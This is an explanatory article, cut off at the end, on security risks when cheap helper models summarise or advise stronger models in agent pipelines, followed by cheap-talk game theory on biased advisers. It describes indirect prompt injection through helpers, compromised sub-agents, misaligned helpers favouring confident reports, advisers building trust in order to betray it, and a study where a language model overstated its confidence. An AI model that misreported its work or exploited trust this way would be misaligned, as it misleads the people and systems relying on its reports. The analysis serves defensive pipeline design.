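# Security risks of helper models that advise stronger models in agent pipelines

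## Helper models and the ways their advice can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps instead of giving a single answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of a task across many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by using tools or messaging other agents. An agent pipeline is a set of models that share one task and pass results to one another. In a common design, a strong, expensive main model makes the decisions, and helper models, which are usually smaller or cheaper, read, search or summarise for it, or give it advice.

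In this design, the main model acts on material it has not read. If a helper's report is wrong, the main model may merge unsafe code or pay the wrong invoice, even if the helper has no access to the code or the bank account. The report reaches the main model through an advice channel, meaning any route by which a helper's output enters the main model's context (the text it can see when it decides what to do next). Summaries, plans, hints and critiques can all be advice channels.

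### Why builders put a cheaper model in between

Language models process text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. Each model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Token charges and context limits are the main reasons to use helper models.

Anthropic's Claude models show how much money and context a helper can save. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, so eight papers fill the million-token context window of the company's recent large models. The *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model, which Anthropic aims at the hardest technical work. Reading the eight papers once therefore costs $8 and leaves no room for anything else. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cost $1 per million input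 tokens in October 2026. If Haiku reads the papers and passes on a 500-token note about each, the total cost is about $1.05, and the main model's context window stays almost empty.

An uncluttered context window also improves the quality of the work. OpenAI's *Subagents* guide for the coding agent Codex describes two problems with a crowded one. Context pollution occurs when noisy intermediate output, such as test logs, buries useful information, and context rot occurs when the model performs worse as less relevant detail accumulates. Helpers can also save time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) notes that three helpers working in parallel finish in roughly the time one would take. But every helper does its own reading and reasoning, and OpenAI warns that such workflows use more tokens in total than comparable single-agent runs, so the saving in money depends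 heavily on the helper's lower price.

Helpers can also improve security. If a builder gives a helper read-only access, a hostile web page that takes control of the helper cannot make it delete a file directly.

### Sub-agents in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main model can act as an orchestrator, which splits up a task and hands parts of it to sub-agents. According to Anthropic, each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a summary. The orchestrator does not see which files the sub-agent opened, what those files contained or which searches found nothing.

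The sub-agent is sometimes as strong as the main model. As of late November 2026, Explore, the built-in sub-agent for searching code, ran on the same model as the main conversation, with one exception. When the main conversation ran on Fable, Explore ran on Opus, a cheaper model, for subscribers and most direct customers. On several cloud platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, it stayed on Fable. Users who want a cheaper search can define their own Explore and assign Haiku to it.

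Anthropic's tool documentation from early December 2026 describes a built-in sub-agent for fetching web pages, available to people who sign in with a claude.ai account. It runs on Haiku, a cheap model, unless the user changes the setting. The main model gives the sub-agent an address and a question, and the sub-agent reads the page and returns an answer. The main model never sees the full text of most pages, and the answer may omit anything the question did not cover.

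Information can also be lost when the main model delegates a task. A sub-agent normally starts without the conversation so far and works from a brief that the main model writes. Explore and web-fetch also skip the project's CLAUDE.md files, where developers keep standing instructions. If a sub-agent has to follow a rule from those files, such as ignoring a certain directory, Anthropic advises restating it in the request.

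Codex works similarly. In one example in OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, a read-only explorer and a documentation researcher, both running on smaller models, gather material for a code review. By September 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6-terra, a faster and cheaper model, for quick scans and large-file review, although a sub-agent used the main agent's model unless someone configured a different one. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes the same pattern for developers building their own agents.

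### One task, from request to action

In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer wants to add user notifications to an unfamiliar program. If the job also used the other documented sub-agents, it might run as follows.

1. The developer makes the request, and the main model writes a brief for Explore. No advice has entered yet, but the brief already settles what the helper will look for.
2. Explore reads dozens of files and returns a summary of how the program currently sends email. Advice enters as a report.
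3. The main model needs to know the rules of an outside email service, so it sends web-fetch a question about the service's documentation. Advice enters as an answer, which may be no longer than a sentence.
4. A planning sub-agent studies the code and proposes a way to build the feature. Advice enters as a plan. A report describes how things are, whereas a plan recommends what to do, so a faulty plan sits one step closer to the action.
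5. The main model edits the program.
6. A fresh sub-agent with read-only access reviews the edits. Advice enters as a critique. A critique that lists no faults is advice too, because it clears the way for the next step.
7. The main model commits the change, with or without a final look from the developer.

The main model acts at steps 5 and 7, and by then four pieces of helper-written text may have influenced its actions.

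A helper's advice can also reach other models by two less visible routes. The first is through files. Anthropic suggests chaining sub-agents so that one writes a design document, the next builds from it and another tests the result. A later agent can then encounter the helper's words as an ordinary project file. The second is through nested sub-agents. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, so the main model may receive a summary of other summaries. By default, each nested sub-agent runs on the same model as the sub-agent that started it, so any sub-agents started by a Haiku reviewer also run on Haiku.

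Anthropic explains that Claude Code scans each helper's final report before the main model reads it, disarms text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages, and adds a warning when a report mentions switching off permission checks. A header for the main model states that instructions or claims of approval inside the report carry no authority from the user. The scan looks for text that resembles a command and does not judge whether content is malicious, so it would not flag a false statement about how the program sends email.

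### Which way the advice runs

Anthropic also sells an "advisor tool", whose name can cause confusion because its advice goes the opposite way, from a stronger model to a weaker one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* introduced it in April 2026 as an inversion of the usual sub-agent pattern. A cheaper model, the executor, carries out the whole task and can stop to consult the stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the executor only signals a request for advice. Anthropic's servers then pass its full transcript to the stronger model, which has no tools and returns text, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The executor then continues the task.

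The motive is again cost. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus advising it. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) call such pairs executor-advisor systems. They trained a small controller to decide when the executor should ask for advice. It recovered 44% to 81% of the gap in success between the two models, at less than half the cost of running the stronger model throughout.

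For security, the important difference between the two designs is which models have seen the evidence. In the advisor tool, the stronger model reads the executor's transcript, including tool results, so its advice is based on material that the executor also has. A sub-agent's report is based on material that the main model does not have. This gives a faulty sub-agent more influence over what the stronger model does, because a cheaper model has read the material and the stronger model has little except the report to go on when it acts.

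### Deceived, compromised and misaligned helpers

A house buyer who lives abroad might send a surveyor to look at the house. The surveyor's report can go wrong in ways that the buyer cannot tell apart.

A deceived helper is an honest model that passes on false or planted content it has read, like a house surveyor who believes a seller's forged damp certificate and reports in good faith that the walls are dry. The planted content may be a false record that contains no instructions. It may also be an instruction, in which case the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or other content that a model will read, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The instructions may be meant for the helper or for the main model that will read the helper's report. Public evidence is strongest for the deceived helper. For example, in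 *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a store of files and had cheaper sub-agents read them for stronger models.

A compromised helper is one whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour), instructions or surrounding software someone else has altered, for example to make it leave out a problem it should report. Weights are hard to tamper with, but a helper's instructions are much easier to reach. In Claude Code, a custom sub-agent is a short text file that a team shares with the rest of its code, and sub-agents can also arrive inside plugins written by other people. Anthropic restricts what plugin sub-agents can configure for this reason. Chu warns that one compromised sub-agent can spread an attacker's aims through a network of agents that trust each other.

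Researchers usually simulate this case by instructing a model to behave badly. In *Under the Influence* (2026), an adviser received helpful or malicious orders and could affect the agent only through its messages. In one test case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator had to consult two of four candidate sub-agents, and one sub-agent was pursuing an attacker's goal. These set-ups closely resemble a compromised helper but are less informative about a helper that nobody has interfered with.

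A misaligned helper can give bad advice without an attacker's involvement, because its training left it pursuing a goal somewhat different from the main model's task. For instance, a summariser might have learned to produce reports that readers rate highly, and confident reports may earn better ratings than accurate ones. There is less public evidence about this failure than about the others. In the nearest experiments, researchers deliberately trained small models to steer stronger ones. This shows what a misaligned helper could do, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

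These cases can overlap. A helper that obeys an instruction it found on a web page then serves whoever planted the instruction, much as a compromised helper would, although nobody has touched its set-up. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Asking a deceived helper for a document's date and origin may expose a forgery, since nothing is causing the helper to hide them. The same question helps little if the helper is compromised, because whoever controls the helper also controls the answer. With a misaligned helper, there may be no planted text to filter out or altered file to restore, only a bias that can't be detected from any single report.

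### Why testing the main model does not test the pipeline

A developer might test an agent's safety by giving the main model forged documents and planted instructions and counting how often it is fooled. This test measures how the model handles original documents, but in the pipeline it reads a helper's paraphrase, which may leave out details that would have raised suspicion, such as a date that does not fit or a missing reference number. Wang and Mannby found that, for several kinds of forgery, strong models almost never accepted a forged record when they read it themselves but accepted it far more often when a cheaper sub-agent read it for them.

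Chu divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a safeguard at one layer has zero power to detect an attack confined to another. That is probably too strong for a working system, since a main model can detect when a report contradicts itself or information the model already has. But it can only do so when the report contains some sign of the problem.

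Testing the helper separately is also not enough. How much harm a bad report does depends on the brief the main model wrote, what the helper left out, and whether the main model checks the source before acting. It also depends on which two models are involved, and that can change without anyone deciding to change it. Explore may run on Opus for one customer and on Fable for another who makes the same request. In a Claude Code setting, the name "haiku" normally refers to whichever version Anthropic currently assigns to it, so a new release can replace the helper in a pipeline whose own files haven't changed. A test result applies only to the pair of models tested, so a developer who swaps either one has to run the test again.

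## The Crawford–Sobel model: what a biased adviser can still convey

No single report exposes a misaligned helper's bias, but a main model that knew about the bias could account for it. Economists have studied how much a biased adviser can achieve when the listener knows about the bias. They call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked.

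Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model that most later work starts from. A sender knows a fact that matters to a decision and sends a message about it to a receiver, who doesn't know the fact and acts after reading the message. In a pipeline, the helper is the sender and the main model is the receiver. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that this kind of model, known as cheap talk, suits advice from language models because the adviser writes after seeing the evidence and cannot commit beforehand to a reporting policy that an outsider could verify.

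### The set-up

Suppose the house surveyor has a stake in a repair firm. Repairs could cost anything from nothing to £100,000, and every figure in that range is equally likely. The surveyor knows the cost, but the buyer does not and has to decide how much money to set aside.

On a scale from 0 to 1, call the true cost the state, ω, and the amount set aside the action, a. The buyer wants the action to equal the state. The surveyor wants it to equal the state plus a bias, b. Both dislike errors in proportion to their square:

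Receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

Sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

This is the uniform, quadratic form of the model. With b = 0.04, the surveyor wants the buyer to set aside £4,000 more than the repairs will cost. Both still want the buyer to set aside more for a house in worse condition, and without some common interest of this kind, the surveyor's messages would carry no information.

The model's predictions concern equilibria, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, breaks this into three conditions. In every state, the sender picks the message that leads to the action it likes best. After every message, the receiver picks the best action given its beliefs. The receiver bases those beliefs on how the sender actually chooses messages, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

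### Why full honesty cannot last

If the surveyor always reported the exact cost and the buyer always believed it, the surveyor could do better by lying. If repairs cost £30,000, a report of £34,000 would produce the sum the surveyor wants. A buyer who knew this would subtract £4,000 from every report, but then the surveyor would gain by adding £8,000.

No choice of code makes full honesty an equilibrium when the sender's bias b is above zero, however small it is. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, considers any set of messages from which the receiver could work out the exact state. When the state is 0, the sender can send the message for state b. The receiver then takes action b, which is the sender's ideal, and the sender's loss falls from b² to zero.

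### Why the messages become intervals

Some information can still get through if the messages are vague. Between any two actions that the receiver might choose in an equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to ω + b, so it wants the lower action when the state is below some cut-off and the higher action when the state is above it. The range of states from 0 to 1 therefore splits into intervals, and a message reveals only which interval contains the state. This is called a partition equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, also shows that when the sender's bias has a fixed size, any two of these actions must lie some minimum distance apart, so there can only be finitely many of them.

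Crawford and Sobel proved the partition result for a much wider class of preferences than the quadratic one. The theorem was correct, but their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*. The result also does not require every state to be equally likely. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015) show in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* that with quadratic losses the interval structure holds for any one-dimensional distribution.

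The lengths of the intervals follow from what happens at the boundaries. Let one interval run from s to t and the next from t to u. Knowing only the interval, the receiver does best by choosing its midpoint, so the two actions are (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2. A sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between them, since otherwise senders on one side of the boundary would switch messages. Its ideal action, t + b, therefore lies halfway between the two:

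t + b = (s + 2t + u)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. A sender at the boundary between two intervals leans towards the higher action, so it is indifferent only if that action overshoots by a lot, which requires a wide upper interval. As a result, the sender's claims must be vague when they favour its bias but can be precise when they run against it. If the surveyor with a stake in repairs reports that almost nothing needs fixing, the buyer can take that nearly at face value.

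The same rule limits the number of intervals. If there are N of them and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

This has to be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies the condition is

N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

### A worked example with b = 0.04

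With b = 0.04, 2/b is 50 and the square root of 51 is about 7.14, so the expression inside the brackets is about 3.07, which rounds up to 4. Four intervals fit because they use 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96 of the available length, but five would need 1.6. The shortest interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before.

| Interval of states | Length | Receiver's action | Repair cost | Buyer sets aside | Contribution to expected loss |
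|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | under £1,000 | £500 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | £1,000 to £18,000 | £9,500 | 0.0004 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | £18,000 to £51,000 | £34,500 | 0.0030 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | over £51,000 | £75,500 | 0.0098 |

The boundary at 0.51 satisfies the indifference condition because a sender there wants the action 0.55, which is 0.205 from each of the two nearest actions, 0.345 and 0.755.

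The last column is calculated from the interval lengths. Within an interval of length ℓ the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. The total is 0.0132. With no advice the buyer would always set aside £50,000, and the expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833. With full honesty it would be zero. Biased advice reduces the expected loss by about 84% compared with no advice. Three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the top interval, where the surveyor's message covers almost half the range. The buyer's typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from about £28,900 without advice to £11,500 with it.

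This bias allows at most four intervals, but equilibria with one, two or three also exist. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0224 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four, so most of the improvement comes from the second interval and very little from the fourth. Economists usually assume the most informative equilibrium because both parties prefer it. Wolitzky describes a further argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving that state. In the three-interval equilibrium, a surveyor who finds nothing wrong wants the buyer to set aside £4,000, but the buyer sets aside about £8,700. Proof that the house is sound would reduce the sum to zero, which is slightly closer to £4,000, so the argument rules this equilibrium out. In the four-interval equilibrium the buyer sets aside £500,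 which the surveyor prefers to zero, so the surveyor has no reason to want proof. This is a reasonable case for the four-interval equilibrium, but the two parties may not arrive at it, so 0.0132 is better read as a lower bound on the receiver's expected loss than as a forecast.

### Babbling

As the bias grows, the maximum number of intervals falls. The figures below refer to the most informative equilibrium at each bias. All but the last row come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues.

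| Bias b | Number of intervals | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

Two intervals must differ in length by 4b, and the whole range has length 1, so even two intervals fit only if b is below 0.25. At 0.25 and above, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the sender's messages have no connection to the state and the receiver ignores them, taking the action that would be best with no advice, here 0.5. Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, because the sender gains nothing by sending informative messages to a receiver who ignores them, and the receiver is right to ignore uninformative messages.

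The advice loses its value gradually as b approaches 0.25. At b = 0.24 the lower interval is only 0.02 long and the receiver's loss is already 0.0784, so the advice is nearly worthless. At 0.25 it becomes completely worthless, even though the parties still have interests in common. A surveyor who wants the buyer to overspend by £25,000 knows a figure that would help them both, but cannot credibly convey any part of it.

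### Lost information and steering

In the Crawford–Sobel model, a biased sender can affect how closely each of the receiver's actions follows the state, by giving or withholding information, but it cannot shift those actions on average in the direction it prefers.

The reason is that the receiver always chooses the average state given the message it has read (the conditional mean). Averaged over all the messages, those choices must equal the average state, which is 0.5 whatever the bias. In the worked example,

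0.01 × 0.005 + 0.17 × 0.095 + 0.33 × 0.345 + 0.49 × 0.755 = 0.5

The buyer sets aside £50,000 on average, which is exactly what repairs cost on average. All the surveyor's exaggeration has bought nothing.

It even leaves the surveyor worse off. Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². In the example, the surveyor's expected loss is 0.0148, but it would be only 0.0016 if the surveyor could guarantee honest reports.

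Individual decisions can still go badly wrong. If repairs cost £52,000, the buyer sets aside £75,500, far more than even the surveyor wanted. If they cost £98,000, the buyer sets aside the same sum and falls £22,500 short. These errors cancel out over many houses, so the surveyor's bias makes the reports less informative without changing the average sum set aside. In a pipeline with a fully wary main model, the helper's bias would likewise make its reports less useful and the main model's decisions less accurate, but it would not shift those decisions towards the helper's goal on average.

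The sender can steer the receiver only if the receiver takes the advice too literally. Ottaviani compares the wary receiver with one that simply does what the sender recommends. The sender then always recommends ω + b, so every action is too high by b. Yet the receiver's expected loss is only b², or 0.0016 in the example, about an eighth of the wary receiver's. Following the advice uses all of the sender's information and adds only a small, constant error. Ottaviani shows that a receiver does better this way than by being wary at every bias where cheap talk conveys anything. A receiver that could commit to following the advice up to a ceiling of 1 − b would do slightly better still. A main model may be unable to make such a commitment, but a developer could write the ceiling into the surrounding software.

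This is a weak argument for trusting helpers, because it depends on the bias being small and on squared error being the right measure of harm. At b = 0.5, following the advice gives a mean squared error of 0.25, three times that of ignoring it. Squared error can also understate the harm from a small constant bias. If an agent pays any invoice that scores above some threshold, adding 0.04 to every score makes it pay a predictable group of bad invoices. Larger errors in both directions would be harder for an attacker to exploit.

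### Which assumptions a pipeline meets

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes the basic model as having one sender, one receiver and one round of communication. Only the sender has private information, and both parties know the rules and each other's preferences. Real pipelines meet only some of these conditions.

The hardest condition to meet is that the receiver knows b, the sender's bias. A helper's report doesn't include a figure for its bias, and nobody intended a misaligned helper to be biased. The receiver is still protected against steering under some uncertainty about b if its beliefs about the possible biases are accurate, but not if the main model mistakes a biased helper for an unbiased one. The receiver must also be rational in a demanding sense: it has to know how the sender chooses its messages and discount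 them correctly. Nothing guarantees that a language model will do this, and it may simply believe what the helper tells it.

The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth. This makes it a reasonable first description of a misaligned helper that has read the evidence, and of a compromised helper whose controller has a steady goal. It doesn't describe a deceived helper, which has no bias. Even a misaligned helper may know only part of the truth, because reading takes time and tokens. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a sender who must pay to gather information and found that such a sender passes on everything it learns, so any gaps come from what it chose not to look up. In a pipeline, a helper's bias might therefore show in which files it opened, even if its summary of those files was accurate.

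The assumption of a single message fits a single delegated task fairly well, but less well when the orchestrator asks follow-up questions or uses the same helper for thousands of tasks. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* has a result for repeated play.

That 2025 paper shows that when both parties are very patient, the receiver's expected loss can stay below about 0.017 however large the bias becomes, because a sender that misleads the receiver now faces worse treatment later. With only a single message and such a large bias, the loss would be the full 0.0833. But the threat works only if both sides remember earlier rounds, and a sub-agent that starts every task afresh has no record of how the main model treated its earlier reports.

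Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that occasional transmission errors can help even within one exchange. Without errors, the best equilibrium at b = 0.1 has two intervals and gives the receiver a loss of 0.0308. If a random message replaces the sender's about once in 126 times, a three-interval equilibrium becomes possible and the loss falls to 0.0300. The chance of an error makes the receiver read low reports as somewhat higher, which brings its response closer to what the sender wants. The gain is tiny here, but it shows that the Crawford–Sobel figures do not limit every way of communicating.

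Most reports also cover more than one dimension, such as a program's speed, its security and the quality of its tests. A sender with an obvious bias on one scale can still give useful information about comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either, but doesn't care which. Praise for both would be worthless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. A helper that overrates every software package equally might likewise rank them honestly, though one that favours a particular package would not.

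Cheap talk also assumes that the receiver cannot check the message. A builder has some choice about this, because a main model can often open the file that a report describes. Sobel's lecture notes show that the kind of proof matters. Suppose a sender with an upward bias can prove that the state is at least as high as its true value. A sender with the highest state will prove it. A sender with the next-highest state will then do the same to avoid being taken for something lower, and so on down until every state is revealed. If the sender can prove only that the state is no higher than its true value, no new equilibria arise. The buyer should therefore ask the surveyor for evidence of damage, since the surveyor has reason to exaggerate damage.

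Finally, the theory assumes that the sender has found its equilibrium strategy, whereas a language model's habits come from training. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the rational sender with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries out messages and repeats those that earn more reward. In simulations without bias, the algorithm learned to deliver at least 98% of the possible benefit, even when its first messages carried no information. With a bias, the partition equilibria were unstable. In the typical simulation, the algorithm used one message for all states above a threshold. It revealed states below the threshold almost exactly but kept inflating its reports, so the meaning of each message kept changing. Both parties did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

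That result depends on a receiver who always knows the algorithm's current strategy and can therefore work out what each inflated report means. A main model lacks this information about its helper. If retraining shifted what the helper meant by "minor issue", a main model that still used the old meaning would misread an otherwise informative report, and its errors could all run in the direction of the helper's bias.

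## When the receiver does not know the adviser's bias

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the buyer knows exactly how much the surveyor wants the buyer to overspend, so the surveyor cannot shift the buyer's decisions on average. Real buyers rarely know this. An honest surveyor and one taking money from the seller will write the same report about a sound house. Later models drop the Crawford–Sobel assumptions one at a time, and the adviser's influence depends heavily on which one they drop.

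### An adviser who may be captured

Suppose the buyer must accept or reject a house that is equally likely to be good or bad. The surveyor knows which it is. With probability p, the surveyor tells the truth. Otherwise, the seller controls the surveyor, who always says "good".

The buyer can fully believe a report of "bad", because only an honest surveyor ever gives one. "Good" is harder to read. Take p = 0.9 and 200 houses, half of them good. All 100 good houses get a good report. Of the 100 bad ones, honest surveyors condemn 90 and captured surveyors pass 10. That makes 110 good reports, of which 100 are right, or 91%. In general,

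P(house is good, given "good") = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − p)) = 1/(2 − p)

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, has a more general version of this formula, for an adviser who may also misread the evidence.

Let G be the gain from accepting a good house and L the loss from accepting a bad one. After a good report, accepting beats rejecting if G/(2 − p) is greater than L(1 − p)/(2 − p), which simplifies to

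L/G < 1/(1 − p)

| Chance that the surveyor is honest (p) | Chance that a "good" house is good | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100 |

If a good house is worth £20,000 to the buyer and p is 0.9, the buyer should follow a good report unless a bad house would cost more than £200,000. A captured surveyor then gets every bad house accepted. If a bad house would cost more than £200,000, the buyer rejects every house, so the surveyor has no influence.

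The buyer is right to follow the report. If a bad house costs the buyer £100,000, following the report earns an average of £5,000 per house, compared with nothing if the buyer rejects every house and £10,000 if the surveyor is certain to be honest. But the more reason the buyer has to trust surveyors in general, the larger the loss a captured surveyor can lead the buyer to risk. At p = 0.99, that loss can be as high as £2 million.

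This changes the earlier result about steering. Suppose the buyer, instead of accepting or rejecting, sets an action between 0 and 1 equal to the probability that the house is good. With p = 0.9, a captured surveyor always leads the buyer to set 0.91, although only half the houses are good. An honest surveyor leads the buyer to set 0.91 for good houses and 0 for bad ones, an average of 0.45. Weighted by how common each kind of surveyor is, these averages still come to 0.5, as in the Crawford–Sobel model, but a buyer who has hired a captured surveyor sets an action that is too high on average.

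Doubt about an adviser's loyalty also makes its good news less credible. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, modeled stock analysts whose incentives may or may not match the investor's. They found that any uncertainty about those incentives prevents full revelation of the analyst's information. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly pass on bad news, but never good news. Blanes i Vidal (2003) predicted that investors would react more to bad news than to good, and that the gap would be wider the more they suspected the analyst. A large database of earnings forecasts supported both predictions. The house example shows the same pattern. At p = 0.9, "bad" lowers the buyer's estimate by 50 percentage points and "good" raises it by 41. At p = 0.5, "good" raises it by only 17.

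### Building a reputation and spending it

A buyer can easily catch a captured surveyor who passes every bad house after seeing a few of them, so a cleverer surveyor would condemn some to avoid suspicion. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. The adviser builds credibility by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. An enemy, whose interests are opposed to the receiver's, sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in this literature the adviser usually builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

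The house example shows how a few honest warnings can make a much larger bad deal seem worth the risk. Suppose a captured surveyor condemns half of the bad houses when the sums are small. An honest surveyor condemns all of them, so each correct warning doubles the odds that the surveyor is honest, from 9 to 1 at the start to 72 to 1 after three warnings. On a final, large deal, the captured surveyor will say "good" whatever the truth. The largest loss worth risking on that deal is now 73 times the gain, up from 10 times before the warnings.

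If the captured surveyor condemned every small bad house, its record would match an honest surveyor's, and a rational buyer would learn nothing from it. The odds would still be 9 to 1 after a thousand correct reports. A buyer who treats a spotless record on small deals as evidence about large ones is in danger. An enemy does best to lie when the prize is worth more than continued trust, so betrayal is most likely when the stakes jump or the relationship is about to end.

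Morris worked through a two-period case with an adviser that always wants the same decision, reads the evidence correctly three times in four, and cares ten times as much about the second decision as the first. This adviser lies most of the time when its reputation is very low or very high, because one report will barely change that reputation. It tells the truth for the sake of its reputation mainly when that reputation is between these extremes. If it cares equally about both decisions, it never tells the truth for this reason.

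### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

Concern for reputation can also lead an honest adviser to give false advice, which is Morris's main point. Suppose again that an honest surveyor reads the evidence correctly three times in four and a captured one always says "good". The buyer's estimate that the surveyor is honest, p, starts at 0.9. If the surveyor says "good" and the house turns out good, p still falls to 0.87, because a captured surveyor is more likely than an honest one to say "good" even about a good house. If the house turns out bad, p falls to 0.69. If the surveyor says "bad", p rises to 1, whatever the house is like.

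An honest surveyor who wants the buyer to listen next time therefore has a reason to condemn a house that looks good. If future decisions matter enough, the first-period report gives the buyer no information, even though the honest surveyor and the buyer want the same thing. This result depends on the surveyor's evidence being unreliable. With perfect evidence, the buyer could treat any report that turned out wrong as proof that the surveyor was captured, and both honest and captured surveyors would tell the truth if they cared enough about the second period.

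Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found a similar effect even when advisers have no future interactions to consider. In their model, a seller knows which of two products, A or B, is better for a customer. The customer may also buy neither, in which case the seller earns nothing. Half of all sellers earn more on A and half earn the same on both, and the customer can't tell which kind a seller is. If the biased sellers always recommend A and the others are honest, a recommendation for A is right two-thirds of the time and one for B is always right. B is then easier to sell, so an unbiased seller gains by recommending it even when A is better. This makes B less credible, but it remains easier to sell until unbiased sellers always recommend it, and then neither recommendation carries any information.

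Chung and Harbaugh tested the model on 80 business students, paired as sellers and customers. When products A and B paid the seller equally, customers accepted 79% of recommendations. When A paid twice as much and customers knew it, sellers falsely recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and customers accepted only 45% of recommendations for A. In the third condition, customers did not know which sellers were biased. Biased sellers falsely recommended A 56% of the time, and unbiased sellers falsely recommended B 51% of the time. Both figures are well below the 100% that the pure theory predicts, probably because many people dislike lying.

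In this third condition, the average lying rates imply that a recommendation for either product was right about 65% of the time, but customers accepted 72% of recommendations for B and only 52% of those for A. They correctly suspected that some sellers were biased toward A, but did not allow for how that suspicion led some unbiased sellers to recommend B even when A was better. A report that goes against the adviser's interest deserves extra trust when the bias is known, but may deserve no more than any other report when the bias is hidden.

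### Unknown honesty and unknown ability

An honest adviser may produce a bad result because it lacks skill, so a bad result does not always reveal dishonesty. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is uncertain about both the adviser's honesty and its skill. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully. A strategic agent, which is paid even when it fails, reports whatever will earn it the most fees over time.

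Suppose a task is worth £1,000 to a user, who can do it herself with £400 of effort or delegate it to an agent that charges £100. Delegating saves her £300, so it is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that half the tasks are easy, and that agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Honest agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, while strategic agents always report it. If 60% of agents are honest, a task with a high-confidence report succeeds 73% of the time and the user should delegate. If only 40% are honest, the figure is 67.5% and she should do the work herself. But if the agents improve, so that 60% of tasks are easy for them, the figure returns to 73% even with 40% honest, so she should delegate despite the larger share of strategic agents.

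Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium when their reports affect their earnings. If they did, the user would attribute every failure after a confident report to bad luck. Failing would then not harm an agent's reputation for honesty, so it could bluff safely. The user sees a task's outcome only if she delegates it, so an agent that expects to fail can hide its weakness by reporting low confidence and losing the job. This motive can even lead an agent to under-report its chances on a task it would probably complete, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

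They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's strategy perfectly could not recover that part.

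### Credulous receivers and costly lies

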